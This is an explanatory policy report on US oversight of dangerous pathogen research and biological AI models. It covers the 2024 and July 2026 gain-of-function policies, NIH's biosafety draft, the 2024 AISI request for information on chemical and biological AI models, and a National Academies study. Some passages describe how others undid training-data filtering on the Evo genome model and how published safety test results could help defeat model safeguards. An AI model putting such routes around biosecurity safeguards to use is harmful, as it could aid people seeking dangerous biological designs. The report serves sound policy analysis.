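The institute also tried to make the central test more precise. OSTP was considering rules for research "reasonably anticipated" to have a dangerous result, and the institute thought researchers needed numbers wherever possible. For influenza, NIH could set a threshold for how tightly a strain binds to the receptors it uses to enter cells. The institute pointed to an existing rule that classifies a Newcastle disease virus as virulent if it scores 0.7 or more on a standard test in day-old chicks. NIH could also hire forecasters to estimate the probability that an experiment would push a pathogen past a threshold.

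### What the May 2024 policy adopted

OSTP accepted part of what the board had recommended. It merged four earlier policies and frameworks into one, as NIH later explained to grant applicants. It also replaced the short list of pathogens with broader categories and paid more attention to threats to crops and livestock, according to ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024). It extended the dual-use rules to a much longer list of agents, mainly those that laboratories must handle under high containment, but not to every pathogen. *Science*, excerpted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, reported that the rules were narrower than the previous year's proposal, which had worried many scientists. Their objections probably had some effect, but scientists had also raised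 them at the board's meetings and in the press, so it is hard to know how much the RFI contributed.

On computational work, the Institute for Progress got little of what it wanted. OSTP encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee research that could produce models directly enabling the design of a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and it put no limits on releasing design tools. It also rejected numerical thresholds, defining an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". Executive Order 14110 did call for an expert study by the National Academies, but Biden signed it only 19 days after the institute filed its comment, so the comment is unlikely to have been the cause.

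Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's rules as too weak, gave the policy an A minus. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that he found it much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

Institutions had a year to prepare. In March 2025, COGR, which represents research universities, and the professional associations of microbiologists and biosafety officers wrote to NIH to ask for a meeting about how it would carry out the policy (COGR, 2025). Six weeks later, the day before the policy was due to take effect, Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace it.

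### The July 2026 policy

Executive Order 14292 gave OSTP 120 days, until early September 2025. OSTP approved a new policy on 20 July 2026, and the White House released it eight days later. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". To meet that definition, research with a biological agent must be capable of causing significant negative consequences for society. It must also seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

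1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules);
2. disrupting a useful immune response to the agent, or making immunisation against it less effective;
3. making the agent resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or helping it evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
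5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent, such as the 1918 influenza virus.

The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson notes with approval in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of these outcomes appeared in Fink's report. The list from Fink's committee has influenced policy for more than twenty years, but the committee wanted experts to review such experiments and did not propose the government's current refusal to fund them.

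Research that only might lead to one of the seven outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and scientists can still get federal money for it. The lead researcher and a review group at the institution must first write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for changing the experiment to keep it outside the banned category. A single "independent third-party review body" then makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable, and the funding agency decides.

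Agencies previously reviewed the research they planned to fund. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in the Wall Street Journal that agencies would no longer be able to grade their own work, according to a *Science* article translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Senator Rand Paul had repeatedly introduced bills to create an independent agency to conduct these reviews, according to Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The new body is less independent than its name suggests, because the funding agencies set it up and its recommendations do not appear to bind them.

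The review body may still be the best opening for outside experts. Its members are to be officials and specialists in fields such as microbiology, biosafety, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. AI is not on the list, though the body may add other fields. It must publish its members' names and report annually on its recommendations. If some of the specialists come from outside government, it will closely resemble a FACA committee. The policy calls for a charter "consistent with applicable law" but does not specify which law.

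Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals meet either definition, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If a project unexpectedly appears to enter the banned category, the researcher must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Violators, whether researchers or their employers, can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, also warns of lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from those who knowingly make false claims for federal money.

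The ban exempts purely computational research, even if scientists use it to design a new biological agent, unless the research involves an "entity of concern". That means research in a country of concern, or research elsewhere abroad by an institution or person of concern. A university in Ohio could therefore use a federal grant to train a model that designs viral genomes. It would need the new review only when it proposed to build a design that might be dangerous. The government would not fund the same training in a country of concern.

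The 2024 policy had encouraged voluntary oversight of computational work. The government also dropped this, and instead told OSTP to convene an interagency group to monitor AI and biology. The exemption for computational work fits poorly with the policy's definition of harm, which includes information hazards, because a workable design for a pandemic virus would be an information hazard before anyone made the virus.

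### Who was consulted, and the dispute over vague terms

Neither the policy nor the government's explanation of it, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, mentions any public consultation. Officials may have talked to outside experts privately. NSABB's status since 2025 is also unclear, because neither the policy nor NIH's published list of its biosafety consultations mentions the board. Gerald Parker, who chaired the board during its 2022–2023 review, was the White House's top biosecurity official when Trump signed the May 2025 order. Parker left that July, a year before OSTP finished the policy. That post could have given Parker more influence over the order than the board's report had, but people outside government can't check because the advice is not public.

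The order left little room for later advice on the definitions. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that, within a day of the signing, several experts told *Science* the wording was vague and too broad, and could curtail low-risk research with large potential benefits. OSTP had fourteen months to respond, yet the policy mostly repeats the order's language. The order covered research that seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, and one of OSTP's changes broadened this to include research with a "substantial risk" of achieving one.

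ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, says the policy replaces "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with a single clear standard. It argues that the government should not fund research that poses some of the highest risks to society without matching benefits, and that independent review will restore public trust. It adds that the policy is not meant to hold back basic research or the development of medical products. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya recalled that he had promised stronger and more transparent oversight at his confirmation hearing. The policy responds to fear of a laboratory accident, which grew after the COVID-19 pandemic because some people suspect that researchers had engineered the virus.

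Critics dispute that the new policy is clear. Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had graded the 2024 policy A minus, told *Science* that the new one could be carried out in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In the article that Huxiu translated, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, accused the administration of trying to discourage all infectious-disease research. She added that scientists often run experiments because they cannot predict the results. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that could detect, prevent and treat illness.

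The policy's text supports much of this complaint. OSTP reused the 2024 wording about a "non-trivial likelihood" to define when research "has the potential" for an outcome. But it did not define "substantial risk" or "could potentially result", the phrases on which the definitions of banned and potentially dangerous research depend. Suppose a laboratory adapts a human virus to infect mice to test a vaccine. It is deliberately changing which species the virus infects, the fifth outcome on the list. Whether the government may fund the work then depends on whether it "could" have significant negative consequences for society, and two competent reviewers might disagree. OSTP asks in a footnote for the benefits of vaccines and treatments to be weighed against the harm, but gives no method. Numerical thresholds like those the Institute for Progress proposed in 2023 would settle some of these cases,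 though officials would struggle to write them for every pathogen.

NIH's actions under the 2025 order show how broadly such rules can be read. It paused 40 projects that year, according to Huxiu, and about half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Others involved antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. These decisions are an imperfect guide to the new policy, because NIH made them before OSTP had written its fuller definitions. But the projects remain paused until NIH sets its own requirements under that policy.

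The rules are unclear even about who must comply. One section requires a review group only at institutions that propose or support federally funded research with the potential to be dangerous gain-of-function research, while another requires one at every institution with any federal life-sciences funding. CITI Program noticed the discrepancy and suggested that agencies may have to resolve it in their guidance. Universities would probably have caught it if there had been a comment period.

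### NIH's biosafety project

NIH was much more open about a related set of rules. On 9 September 2025 it announced that it would modernise biosafety oversight, including 1970s guidelines on how laboratories should contain genetically engineered material. These guidelines mainly cover how to do research safely, while OSTP's policy determines whether the government will fund certain experiments.

NIH held six regional listening sessions between September 2025 and February 2026. Anyone could attend the January session for free and register to speak, according to *third regional listening session to modernize and strengthen biosafety oversight* (2026), an announcement from MABioN, the regional biosafety network that co-hosted it. The sessions drew more than 4,000 views online. The sessions and an online form brought in over 200 comments, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

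Officials also held 11 meetings with associations, companies and other organisations, and seven with institutional biosafety committees, which approve this kind of research locally. NIH published a summary of each meeting. In its summary of a January 2026 meeting with Biosafety Now, which campaigns for stricter controls, NIH (2026) was careful to call the advice "individual input", which does not require a FACA charter.

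Most of the 18 meetings were with people who run, supervise or advise on laboratory safety. ABSA International (2026), the biosafety officers' association, surveyed people in these roles in 2025 and 2026 and used the results in its response to NIH. The list of meetings includes no AI company or organisation devoted to biological AI models, although people with that expertise could have spoken at a listening session or sent a comment.

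Jaspreet Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, advised a House subcommittee on 17 December to make sure that NIH's project addressed the use of AI to design biological agents and toxins. Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, explained that the existing guidelines assume a researcher chooses each genetic change, so a biosafety committee can judge the risk from the original organism and the intended change. But a generative model may draw on anything in its training data, and the researcher may not know why it produced a particular sequence. Pannu wanted NIH to specify when a human biosafety expert must review AI-generated designs and how that expert should choose the precautions.

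Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute had already used a genome model to generate hundreds of designs for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and found 16 that worked in the laboratory. *Science* published the results in August 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Scientists Sound Alarm on AI-Generated Biological Viruses Amid Unregulated Industry*. In a related article, Pannu's Johns Hopkins colleagues Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke warned that the governance needed to steer this ability safely did not yet exist.

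NIH released its draft policy on 19 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The draft extends the rules from genetically engineered material to other biological hazards, including natural pathogens, and lets institutions use quicker reviews for low-risk work. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) shows that the draft's definition of a "novel agent or organism" includes organisms made by "synthetic biology in conjunction with artificial intelligence". If no official source recommends safety precautions for a novel agent, both NIH and the local biosafety committee must approve the research before it starts.

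This partly answers Pannu's concern, but the draft's method for assessing synthetic organisms still depends on knowing where the sequences came from. Researchers must identify the risk group of every source organism, the share of the genome each contributed and the expected function of each sequence. They should start by assuming that every sequence will work as it did in its original host. This method suits a virus assembled from parts of three known viruses, but it is harder to apply to a genome written by a model trained on many thousands of genomes, because the new sequence may have no identifiable source organisms. The draft also doesn't explain whether a committee may approve hundreds of AI designs as a batch or must look at each one.

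Pannu's testimony may not have influenced the AI wording. Pannu asked Congress to direct NIH, but in its notice NIH credits its own consultations and does not mention any instruction from Congress. The draft still gave AI specialists specific text to improve. NIH asked for comments on biosecurity and on gaps in the draft's coverage, and it accepted anonymous replies. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026), slides from the last listening session, lists autumn 2026 as the planned publication date for the final policy. Under the draft, the policy would take effect six months later.

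### Guidance due by January 2027

How the July 2026 policy works in practice will depend on guidance from the agencies that fund research. They had until about 17 November 2026 (120 days) to give institutions guidance on responsibilities and review standards, and they have until about 16 January 2027 (180 days) to issue implementation guidance suited to their own missions. The policy provides no public comment period for either, but agencies must "coordinate with relevant stakeholders" and address institutions' questions and concerns. The Executive Office of the President must approve every implementation plan.

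Universities therefore have a recognised way to raise problems with the guidance, but independent experts do not. Experts can write to an agency or work through a university or scientific society. An agency may also invite comments, as NIH did with its biosafety draft, but the Administrative Procedure Act does not require this because the rules are conditions on federal funding. Universities may not want a comment period. Potentially dangerous gain-of-function research is suspended until the guidance and the review body are in place, so any delay would keep their projects on hold for longer.

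## The 2024 request for information on chemical and biological AI models

On 4 October 2024 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at NIST asked the public how developers should test, release and safeguard AI models for chemistry and biology. The request dealt more directly with AI and biological risk than any other federal request for information of the period. Seven weeks after comments closed, President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of the institute's work. NIST does not appear to have published a summary of the answers or any guidance based on them.

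### What the institute asked and who answered

In the notice, NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), AISI defined its subject broadly. "Chem-bio AI models" were any that could help analyse, predict or generate novel chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions, from protein design tools to platforms that run experiments on their own. AISI asked 23 lettered questions in five groups:

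1. how to assess models for dangerous capabilities;
2. how to reduce misuse, for example by managing training data or securing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training);
3. what risks arise when models work together or run automated laboratories;
4. how the models strengthen or weaken existing defences, such as DNA synthesis screening;
5. what further research and cooperation would make the models safer.

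Commenters had 60 days, until 3 December. AISI apparently did not extend the deadline, since its announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Issues Request for Information Related to Responsible Development* (NIST, 2024), still gave that date when last updated in February 2025. AISI named a contact, Stephanie Guerra, and promised to consider relevant answers on any topic. It did not say which questions mattered most, and some were very broad, such as how academia, industry, civil society and government should cooperate.

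NIST's announcement gives no count of the responses. At least six groups published theirs, five of them dated on the last possible day:

- Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024), 32 pages from a university centre that studies pandemics and biological weapons;
- Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations for Chemical*, from members of Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 laboratories that develop or use protein-design software;
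- EBRC's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), from the engineering-biology partnership that ran the DNA screening workshops;
- Batalis and Venkatram (2024), in *RFI Response*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology;
- Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024), from a body that represents large AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI;
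- Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), from an advocacy organisation in Washington.

Most of these organisations employ people to write about policy, but the academic laboratories and small companies that develop most biological AI models do not. Curtis and colleagues explained that working scientists often have no time, money or career incentive to comment, and that the non-profit organisations that comment for them may not represent their views. To gather scientists' views, they held a roundtable and a workshop at the consortium's conferences and ran a two-minute survey. Up to 54 people answered each question, about three quarters of them during a meeting in Denmark, so the results reflect the views of European protein designers more than American ones. The survey still provided better evidence of researchers' views than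 most comments do.

### What the respondents agreed on

Nobody thought good tests for biological models already existed. Developers of large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, can check whether a model refuses a dangerous request. That check does not work for a tool that takes in a string of amino acids and returns a protein structure, because no one can tell the user's intentions from the input. Biological tools also differ so much in their inputs and outputs that no single test could cover them all.

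Several respondents wanted stronger checks on DNA orders, since a digital design can't hurt anyone until someone makes it. The Center for AI Policy put mandatory screening by DNA suppliers and cloud laboratories first among its five recommendations. Curtis and colleagues wanted federal grants and competitions for software that could recognise a dangerous protein by its predicted function, even when its sequence doesn't resemble any on a screening list. They added that getting suppliers worldwide to use existing tools might be more urgent.

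Three responses independently proposed reviewing risky models before anyone builds them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted a body of AI and biosecurity experts to review proposals with the funding agency, and to be able to refuse approval. EBRC wanted an expert panel to advise on publicly funded projects likely to cross a danger threshold. Curtis and colleagues preferred a voluntary approach, in which NIST would supply assessment tools and expert advice, and funders would favour applicants who used them. They had found four cases in which developers assessed the risks of their own models. In all four, the assessment seems to have started after the main training run, and nobody had decided beforehand what result would require a safeguard.

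This was probably the best chance for a compromise, because the scientists most worried about new restrictions had proposed a mild form of early review. Federal policy has since moved away from such review, and the July 2026 policy on dangerous pathogen research exempts most purely computational work.

### Which capabilities to test

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted AISI to focus on capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, such as designing virus variants that evade immunity or spread between species. Curtis and colleagues largely agreed, and also wanted tests to measure whether a model can give a pathogen dangerous characteristics rather than whether it can produce a particular listed organism.

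The two groups disagreed about whether to treat the computing power used to train a model as a warning sign. Biden's 2023 order had based its reporting threshold for biological models on this measure. Curtis and colleagues called it an especially poor guide to danger in biology. Their best example was GEMME, one of the most effective programs for predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, which a typical laptop can train in minutes. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security accepted that small models could be dangerous but kept the threshold as one of three triggers for scrutiny. The other two were a developer's claim that a model had a worrying capability, and training on highly sensitive data.

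Respondents disagreed more sharply about "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone compared with working without it. EBRC wanted the government to prioritize measuring it. EBRC reasoned that some developers will never adopt safeguards, so officials need to know how much the models help in order to decide how tightly to guard equipment and materials. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thought that trials with human volunteers suited chatbots but not biological models on their own. Such trials measure access to existing knowledge, whereas a biological model might produce a new dangerous design. The two positions are closer than they look, because EBRC's definition of uplift doesn't require volunteers. A tester could instead compare a new model with the best existing software, which is what Curtis and colleagues meant when they asked AISI to consider "marginal risk".

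The Frontier Model Forum focused mainly on what happens when a chatbot helps someone use a biological tool. It proposed that experts write out specific attack scenarios, find the technical steps where an attacker would get stuck, and test whether AI removes those obstacles. Two other respondents gave different accounts of a Microsoft experiment on this question, in which researchers asked GPT-4 to write instructions for Rosetta, the protein-design software. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security reported that GPT-4 could give step-by-step guidance. Curtis and colleagues, who know the software well, reported that it had mostly repeated existing tutorials and made several mistakes. An official who read only one comment would have been misled about how settled the matter was. Neither account is much use now, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and AI agents have improved so much since then.

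Batalis and Venkatram doubted that officials would learn much from testing models for harmful outputs. The physics that keeps a medicine stable also keeps a toxin stable, so a model that can improve one can improve the other. A model that fails to design a toxin may simply be bad at designing proteins.

### Open release

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked for guidelines that would keep developers from openly publishing the code, data or weights of models that have pandemic-level capabilities or could easily be modified to have them. Approved researchers would use these models through a controlled service. The center expected the vast majority of biological models to stay open.

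Its main evidence was Evo, a genome model from the Arc Institute. The developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data, but they released the weights. Within weeks, other researchers had trained the model further on viral sequences. EBRC reported the same episode. Curtis and colleagues described the filtering as a precaution but did not mention that other researchers had undone it, a serious omission in an argument for open weights.

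There were also strong arguments against controlling access to the models. Scientists need the code and weights to check each other's results, and many have made advances by modifying the internals of published models. A small laboratory may also be unable to run an access system for years, which would leave nobody able to get the model. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggested using commercial hosting platforms, and Curtis and colleagues asked for outside support if controls proved necessary. Public money for hosting might therefore have met both groups' concerns about cost, but it would not have settled their main disagreement. Curtis and colleagues insisted that controls should not limit further development by other researchers, while the centre wanted controls partly to stop people from freely retraining the most dangerous models.

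Distrust made agreement harder. Most scientists who answered the Rosetta survey did not find past safety justifications for restricting protein-design tools credible, and some suspected companies of using biosecurity as an excuse to protect commercial secrets. Google DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, without its code, then promised to release more after scientists protested. The Johns Hopkins experts agreed that developers often keep models closed for commercial reasons. But survey respondents' opinions varied widely on whether safety could ever justify restrictions.

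The Center for AI Policy wanted mandatory evaluations and asked the government to consider licensing certain models. It did not mention open weights or training data in its five main recommendations, but a licence could include conditions on both.

### Controls over data

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security offered the most precise proposal on data. It defined "highly sensitive biological data" as data that meet two conditions. They must concern a pathogen that could cause a pandemic or be modified to do so. They must also either describe a dangerous trait of the pathogen, such as how it spreads or evades immunity, or help someone get around DNA screening. The center wanted the government to keep new or unpublished data of this kind off the open internet and give approved researchers access, as NIH already does with some human genetic data.

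EBRC said controls on publicly developed datasets were "likely not feasible" because they would require a cultural change among researchers around the world. It considered controls on private datasets conceivable but thought other scientists might recreate the data. Batalis and Venkatram accepted that officials might define a small set of risky data, such as particular genetic elements from regulated pathogens, but thought any broader boundary would be subjective. They also warned that a model trained without data on a dangerous class of molecules might fail to avoid it. They preferred that NIST write standards to make biological databases more consistent and useful.

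These positions are partly compatible, because restricting unpublished measurements of how mutations make a virus spread would not require anyone to withdraw the millions of sequences already online. But the Johns Hopkins experts also wanted official guidance on which public datasets or virus families developers should leave out of training, and the Georgetown researchers disagreed with them on this.

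### A worked example: question 1(a)

In question 1(a), AISI asked what methods, tools and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) exist, or could exist, for assessing the dangerous capabilities of chemical and biological models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security answered that developers could assess these capabilities with benchmarks they already run to show how good their models are.

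Its evidence came from ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale. The developers had trained one version without sequences from potentially dangerous viruses and another with them. They tested how well both could predict the effects of mutations on viral proteins without extra training. They scored the predictions against results from deep mutational scanning, in which laboratories make many mutant versions of a protein and measure how well each one works. The filtered version did worse on viral proteins, but the filtering did not unduly harm its performance on other proteins.

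The centre therefore recommended that developers of models that generate protein or genome sequences run the viral-protein test as a safety check. The public collection ProteinGym already held 217 datasets of the kind needed, and the centre suggested turning the test into a standard package that small laboratories could run easily.

An official at AISI could have started work on this test within weeks. It needed no new law and no experiments on dangerous viruses, and developers already knew how to run it. Staff would have had to pick out the relevant viral datasets, write a common procedure and ask a few developers to try it. The ESM3 comparison also partly answers Batalis and Venkatram's objection, because a tester who scores viral and non-viral proteins separately can tell a safer model from one that is bad at biology in general.

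The official would still not have known what score should cause concern, because the centre set no threshold. It also left the consequences of a bad result to a future "process of governance". If GEMME, which trains on a laptop, is among the best programs at this task, a large new model that scores highly may add little to what an attacker could already do. AISI would therefore have needed to compare every score with that of the best freely available tool. The ability to predict how mutations affect one protein also falls far short of the ability to design a virus that spreads between people, and EBRC warned that current tests correlate poorly with laboratory results.

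The evidence for filtering was also mixed. The centre pointed out that when researchers removed whole categories of protein shapes from another model's training data, its performance on those shapes changed little. Acknowledging this made the response more useful, because officials could see which claims to check before NIST relied on them.

Other requests were harder for AISI to act on. NIST writes voluntary standards and cannot license models or compel anyone to test them, so three of the Center for AI Policy's five recommendations needed Congress or another agency. AISI could act on the other two, better evaluations and research on safeguards, but most respondents wanted those. The Frontier Model Forum mostly listed topics for more research, which might help someone plan a grant programme but not draft guidance. The Johns Hopkins experts suggested a much smaller change, deleting the word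 "novel" from AISI's definition of the models, because it is hard to tell when an AI-generated sequence is truly new. Agencies often accept small edits like this, as HHS did with its DNA screening guidance, but they need a draft to put them in, and AISI had published only questions.

### Information hazards

AISI encouraged respondents to give concrete examples and told them to attach copies of any studies that were not widely published. It warned that it would post every relevant comment online "without change or redaction". It advised people to leave out anything they did not want to make public, such as personal or business information, but did not mention dangerous biology.

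Suppose a laboratory discovers that a freely available model can redesign a virus's surface protein so that existing antibodies no longer recognise it. To convince a sceptical official, the scientists would want their comment to name the model and include their instructions to it, the resulting sequences and the test results. Each of these details could help an attacker, but without them the comment would be only a general warning that AI might be misused.

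Some respondents warned that testing for dangerous capabilities, or even describing them, could itself create risks. EBRC said that people could use safety test results to defeat a model's safeguards, and that even a precise definition of a dangerous capability might give them a target. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security advised against trying to make biological models produce dangerous designs just to prove that they can. It preferred proxies, such as testing whether a model can make a harmless microbe more transmissible. It also worried that other countries might mistake American tests on dangerous agents for weapons research. The Frontier Model Forum also warned of "attention hazards", the risk of drawing people's attention to a dangerous idea.

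Public dockets therefore give officials a skewed picture. The six responses rely mainly on published research, general reasoning and surveys. Curtis and colleagues reasonably complained that there was little empirical evidence about the risks of computational biology. Some of that evidence may not exist, and some may be missing because it would be irresponsible to post it publicly.

The notice included no confidential way to comment. NIST did not accept comments by email, post or fax, and gave Guerra's contact details only for questions about the RFI. A scientist with a sensitive finding could still have used them to ask for a private conversation, which is probably the most practical option. The public comment can describe the finding in general terms, explain what kind of evidence supports it and offer to brief staff in person. But anything the scientist sends to NIST becomes an agency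 record that others can request under the Freedom of Information Act, which has no general exemption for dangerous science. The exemptions for classified and commercial information may not cover a university biologist's unpublished result, so it is safer to show it to officials than to leave them a copy.

The institute also had a consortium of outside organisations, whose Task Force 4.2 covered chemical and biological risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security knew of no other forum that covered the whole range of biological models, but noted that their developers were largely absent from the task force and urged AISI to recruit them in the new year. The center also proposed a permanent forum, run with the Energy Department, where companies, officials and outside experts could share sensitive findings, possibly including classified ones. This would protect the information better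 than a public docket, but it would exclude many of the people who build the models, because security clearances are slow to get and generally unavailable to foreigners, and the protein-design community is spread around the world.

### What happened after January 2025

AISI had said only that responses "may inform" its approach to biosecurity evaluations and safeguards. When NIST last updated its announcement of the RFI, two weeks after Trump took office, it added no summary, findings or next steps. Staff may have used the responses internally, perhaps to design their own tests of AI models, but outsiders cannot tell which comments had an effect.

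Commenters could better judge how AISI responded to feedback on a related document, NIST AI 800-1, because it published drafts before and after taking comments. The document is voluntary guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, and AISI released the second draft on 15 January 2025. In *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback, including more detail on timing across a model's life. It could not make the same comparison for the chemical and biological RFI, which had no earlier draft. The changes do not prove that the Center's comment caused them, since others may have asked for the same thing, but they show that AISI had moved in the direction the Center wanted.

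That success was also limited. AISI had written the draft to carry out Biden's order, according to Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology 2025* (2025), a listing of Federal Register notices. Trump revoked the order five days after the draft came out. A year later the institute, by then renamed CAISI, was still citing the second draft of the guidance.

Respondents to the 2024 RFI had to repeat themselves. EBRC's *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document* (2025), published in March 2025, asked NIST to work with scientists to characterise the risks of specialised chemical and biological design tools, the subject of the RFI EBRC had answered in December 2024. The same month, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the White House to have "AISI or its equivalent" develop ways of testing AI models for biosecurity weaknesses. By then the Center's experts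 could not be sure which office would do the work. They had already taken much of the data section of their December response from a comment they sent to the Energy Department three weeks earlier. Reusing a well-researched answer makes it easier to keep pressing a point as responsibility moves between agencies.

### The January 2026 RFI on AI agents

CAISI's January 2026 RFI on the security of AI agents had almost the same structure and comment period as the 2024 notice, but staff explained much more clearly what they wanted. Besides marking priority questions, they named their main audience (developers and deployers of AI agents, and computer security researchers), listed subjects to leave out, such as ordinary chatbots, and required respondents to state which questions they were answering. In several questions, they asked how mature a method was in research and in practice, which would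 help them separate tested techniques from ideas. The 2024 notice had none of these instructions, so respondents had to guess how much detail AISI wanted and on which subjects.

In 2026, CAISI staff also had more existing work to build on. They cited CAISI's research on hijacking AI agents and six NIST publications, documents that good answers could help them revise. In 2024, AISI had cited only the government's policy on dangerous pathogen research and a voluntary statement by protein designers. CAISI also listed more specific uses for the answers, including technical guidelines and methods for measuring security, but it again did not promise a summary or reply.

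The request did not improve confidentiality. In question 3(c), CAISI asked which disclosures about AI systems could create new vulnerabilities and how the parties involved should keep them secure. Respondents had to answer on the same public website, under the same warning that officials would not remove anything from their responses.

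## The National Academies' 2025 study of AI and biology

In his October 2023 order on AI, President Biden gave the Defense Department 120 days to hire the National Academies to study how AI could increase or reduce biological risk. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private, non-profit institutions that advise the government under a charter Congress granted in 1863. Members of an Academies committee question officials, argue with one another and make joint recommendations, whereas people who answer a government request for information write separately. The Academies published the report in March 2025, less than eight weeks after President Trump revoked the order.

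### How a commissioned study works

The agency and the Academies first agree on a contract and a statement of task, which sets out the questions the committee must answer. Academies staff then gather suggestions for committee members from many sources, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional list. According to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*, the public has 20 days to comment on these appointments and can send other feedback at any time during the study.

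The committee collects evidence, mostly in open meetings, and writes its report in private. Independent reviewers, whose names the committee does not know, check whether the evidence supports each conclusion. Under the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, even the sponsor cannot receive the report until this review is complete.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) has a separate section for National Academies committees, which Congress added in December 1997 after a federal appeals court ruled that the ordinary rules applied to one of them. The Act's definition of an advisory committee, reproduced by the Department of Commerce (2024), now excludes any committee that the National Academy of Sciences creates. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Public Administration*, an agency that has commissioned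 a study may use the advice only if the Academies followed a shorter list of rules.

| | Ordinary FACA committee | National Academies committee |
|---|---|---|
| Federal role | A federal officer attends every meeting | No federal management or control |
| Members | The agency seeks a fair balance of views | The Academies choose, publish names and biographies, and take comments |
| Meetings | Open unless a legal exemption applies | Open when outsiders give evidence, closed for deliberation |
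| Records | Detailed minutes | A brief summary of each closed meeting, and outsiders' written evidence |
| Reviewers | No equivalent rule | The Academies name outside reviewers after publication |

The Academies must also try to exclude anyone with a relevant conflict of interest. They may make an exception if they disclose the conflict and consider it unavoidable. Their policy defines a conflict as unavoidable if they could not find anyone else who had the right expertise, was available and had no conflict. The watchdog POGO (2021) has urged them to collect and publish more information about members' interests.

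These rules allow more confidentiality than a public docket. The Academies may close an evidence session, or publish only a shortened report, to protect information that the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) exempts from release. An Academies panel reviewing biotechnology research at the Army's laboratory in Adelphi, Maryland, closed much of a three-day meeting on these grounds, according to the National Academies' *Panel on Assessment of Sciences of Biotechnology and Biological Sciences* (2024). But if no exemption covered a biologist's dangerous unpublished result, the Academies would have to give any written version to anyone who asked.

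### Who set the scope

The White House listed four subjects in the 2023 order. The first was how AI could increase biosecurity risks, including through generative models trained on biological data. The second was the security risk of training such models on data the government owns or funds, especially data about pathogens. The third was how AI could reduce biosecurity risks, and the fourth was anything else about AI and synthetic biology that the Defense Secretary thought appropriate.

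The committee's task for the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) focused on tools trained on biological data and on whether they could help someone design an agent capable of causing an epidemic. The committee treated general-purpose chatbots as out of scope, except as a possible way to operate biological tools in future. It therefore did not assess whether a chatbot could coach a novice through laboratory work, which is one of the two main concerns about AI and biology.

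The National Academies thanked the Defense Department for its guidance in forming the study's scope. An expert who wanted the study to include chatbots would have done best to approach officials before they signed the contract, which was due by late February 2024. Members could still widen the study somewhat after that, and they added threats that would cause only local harm, such as toxins.

### The committee and its sources

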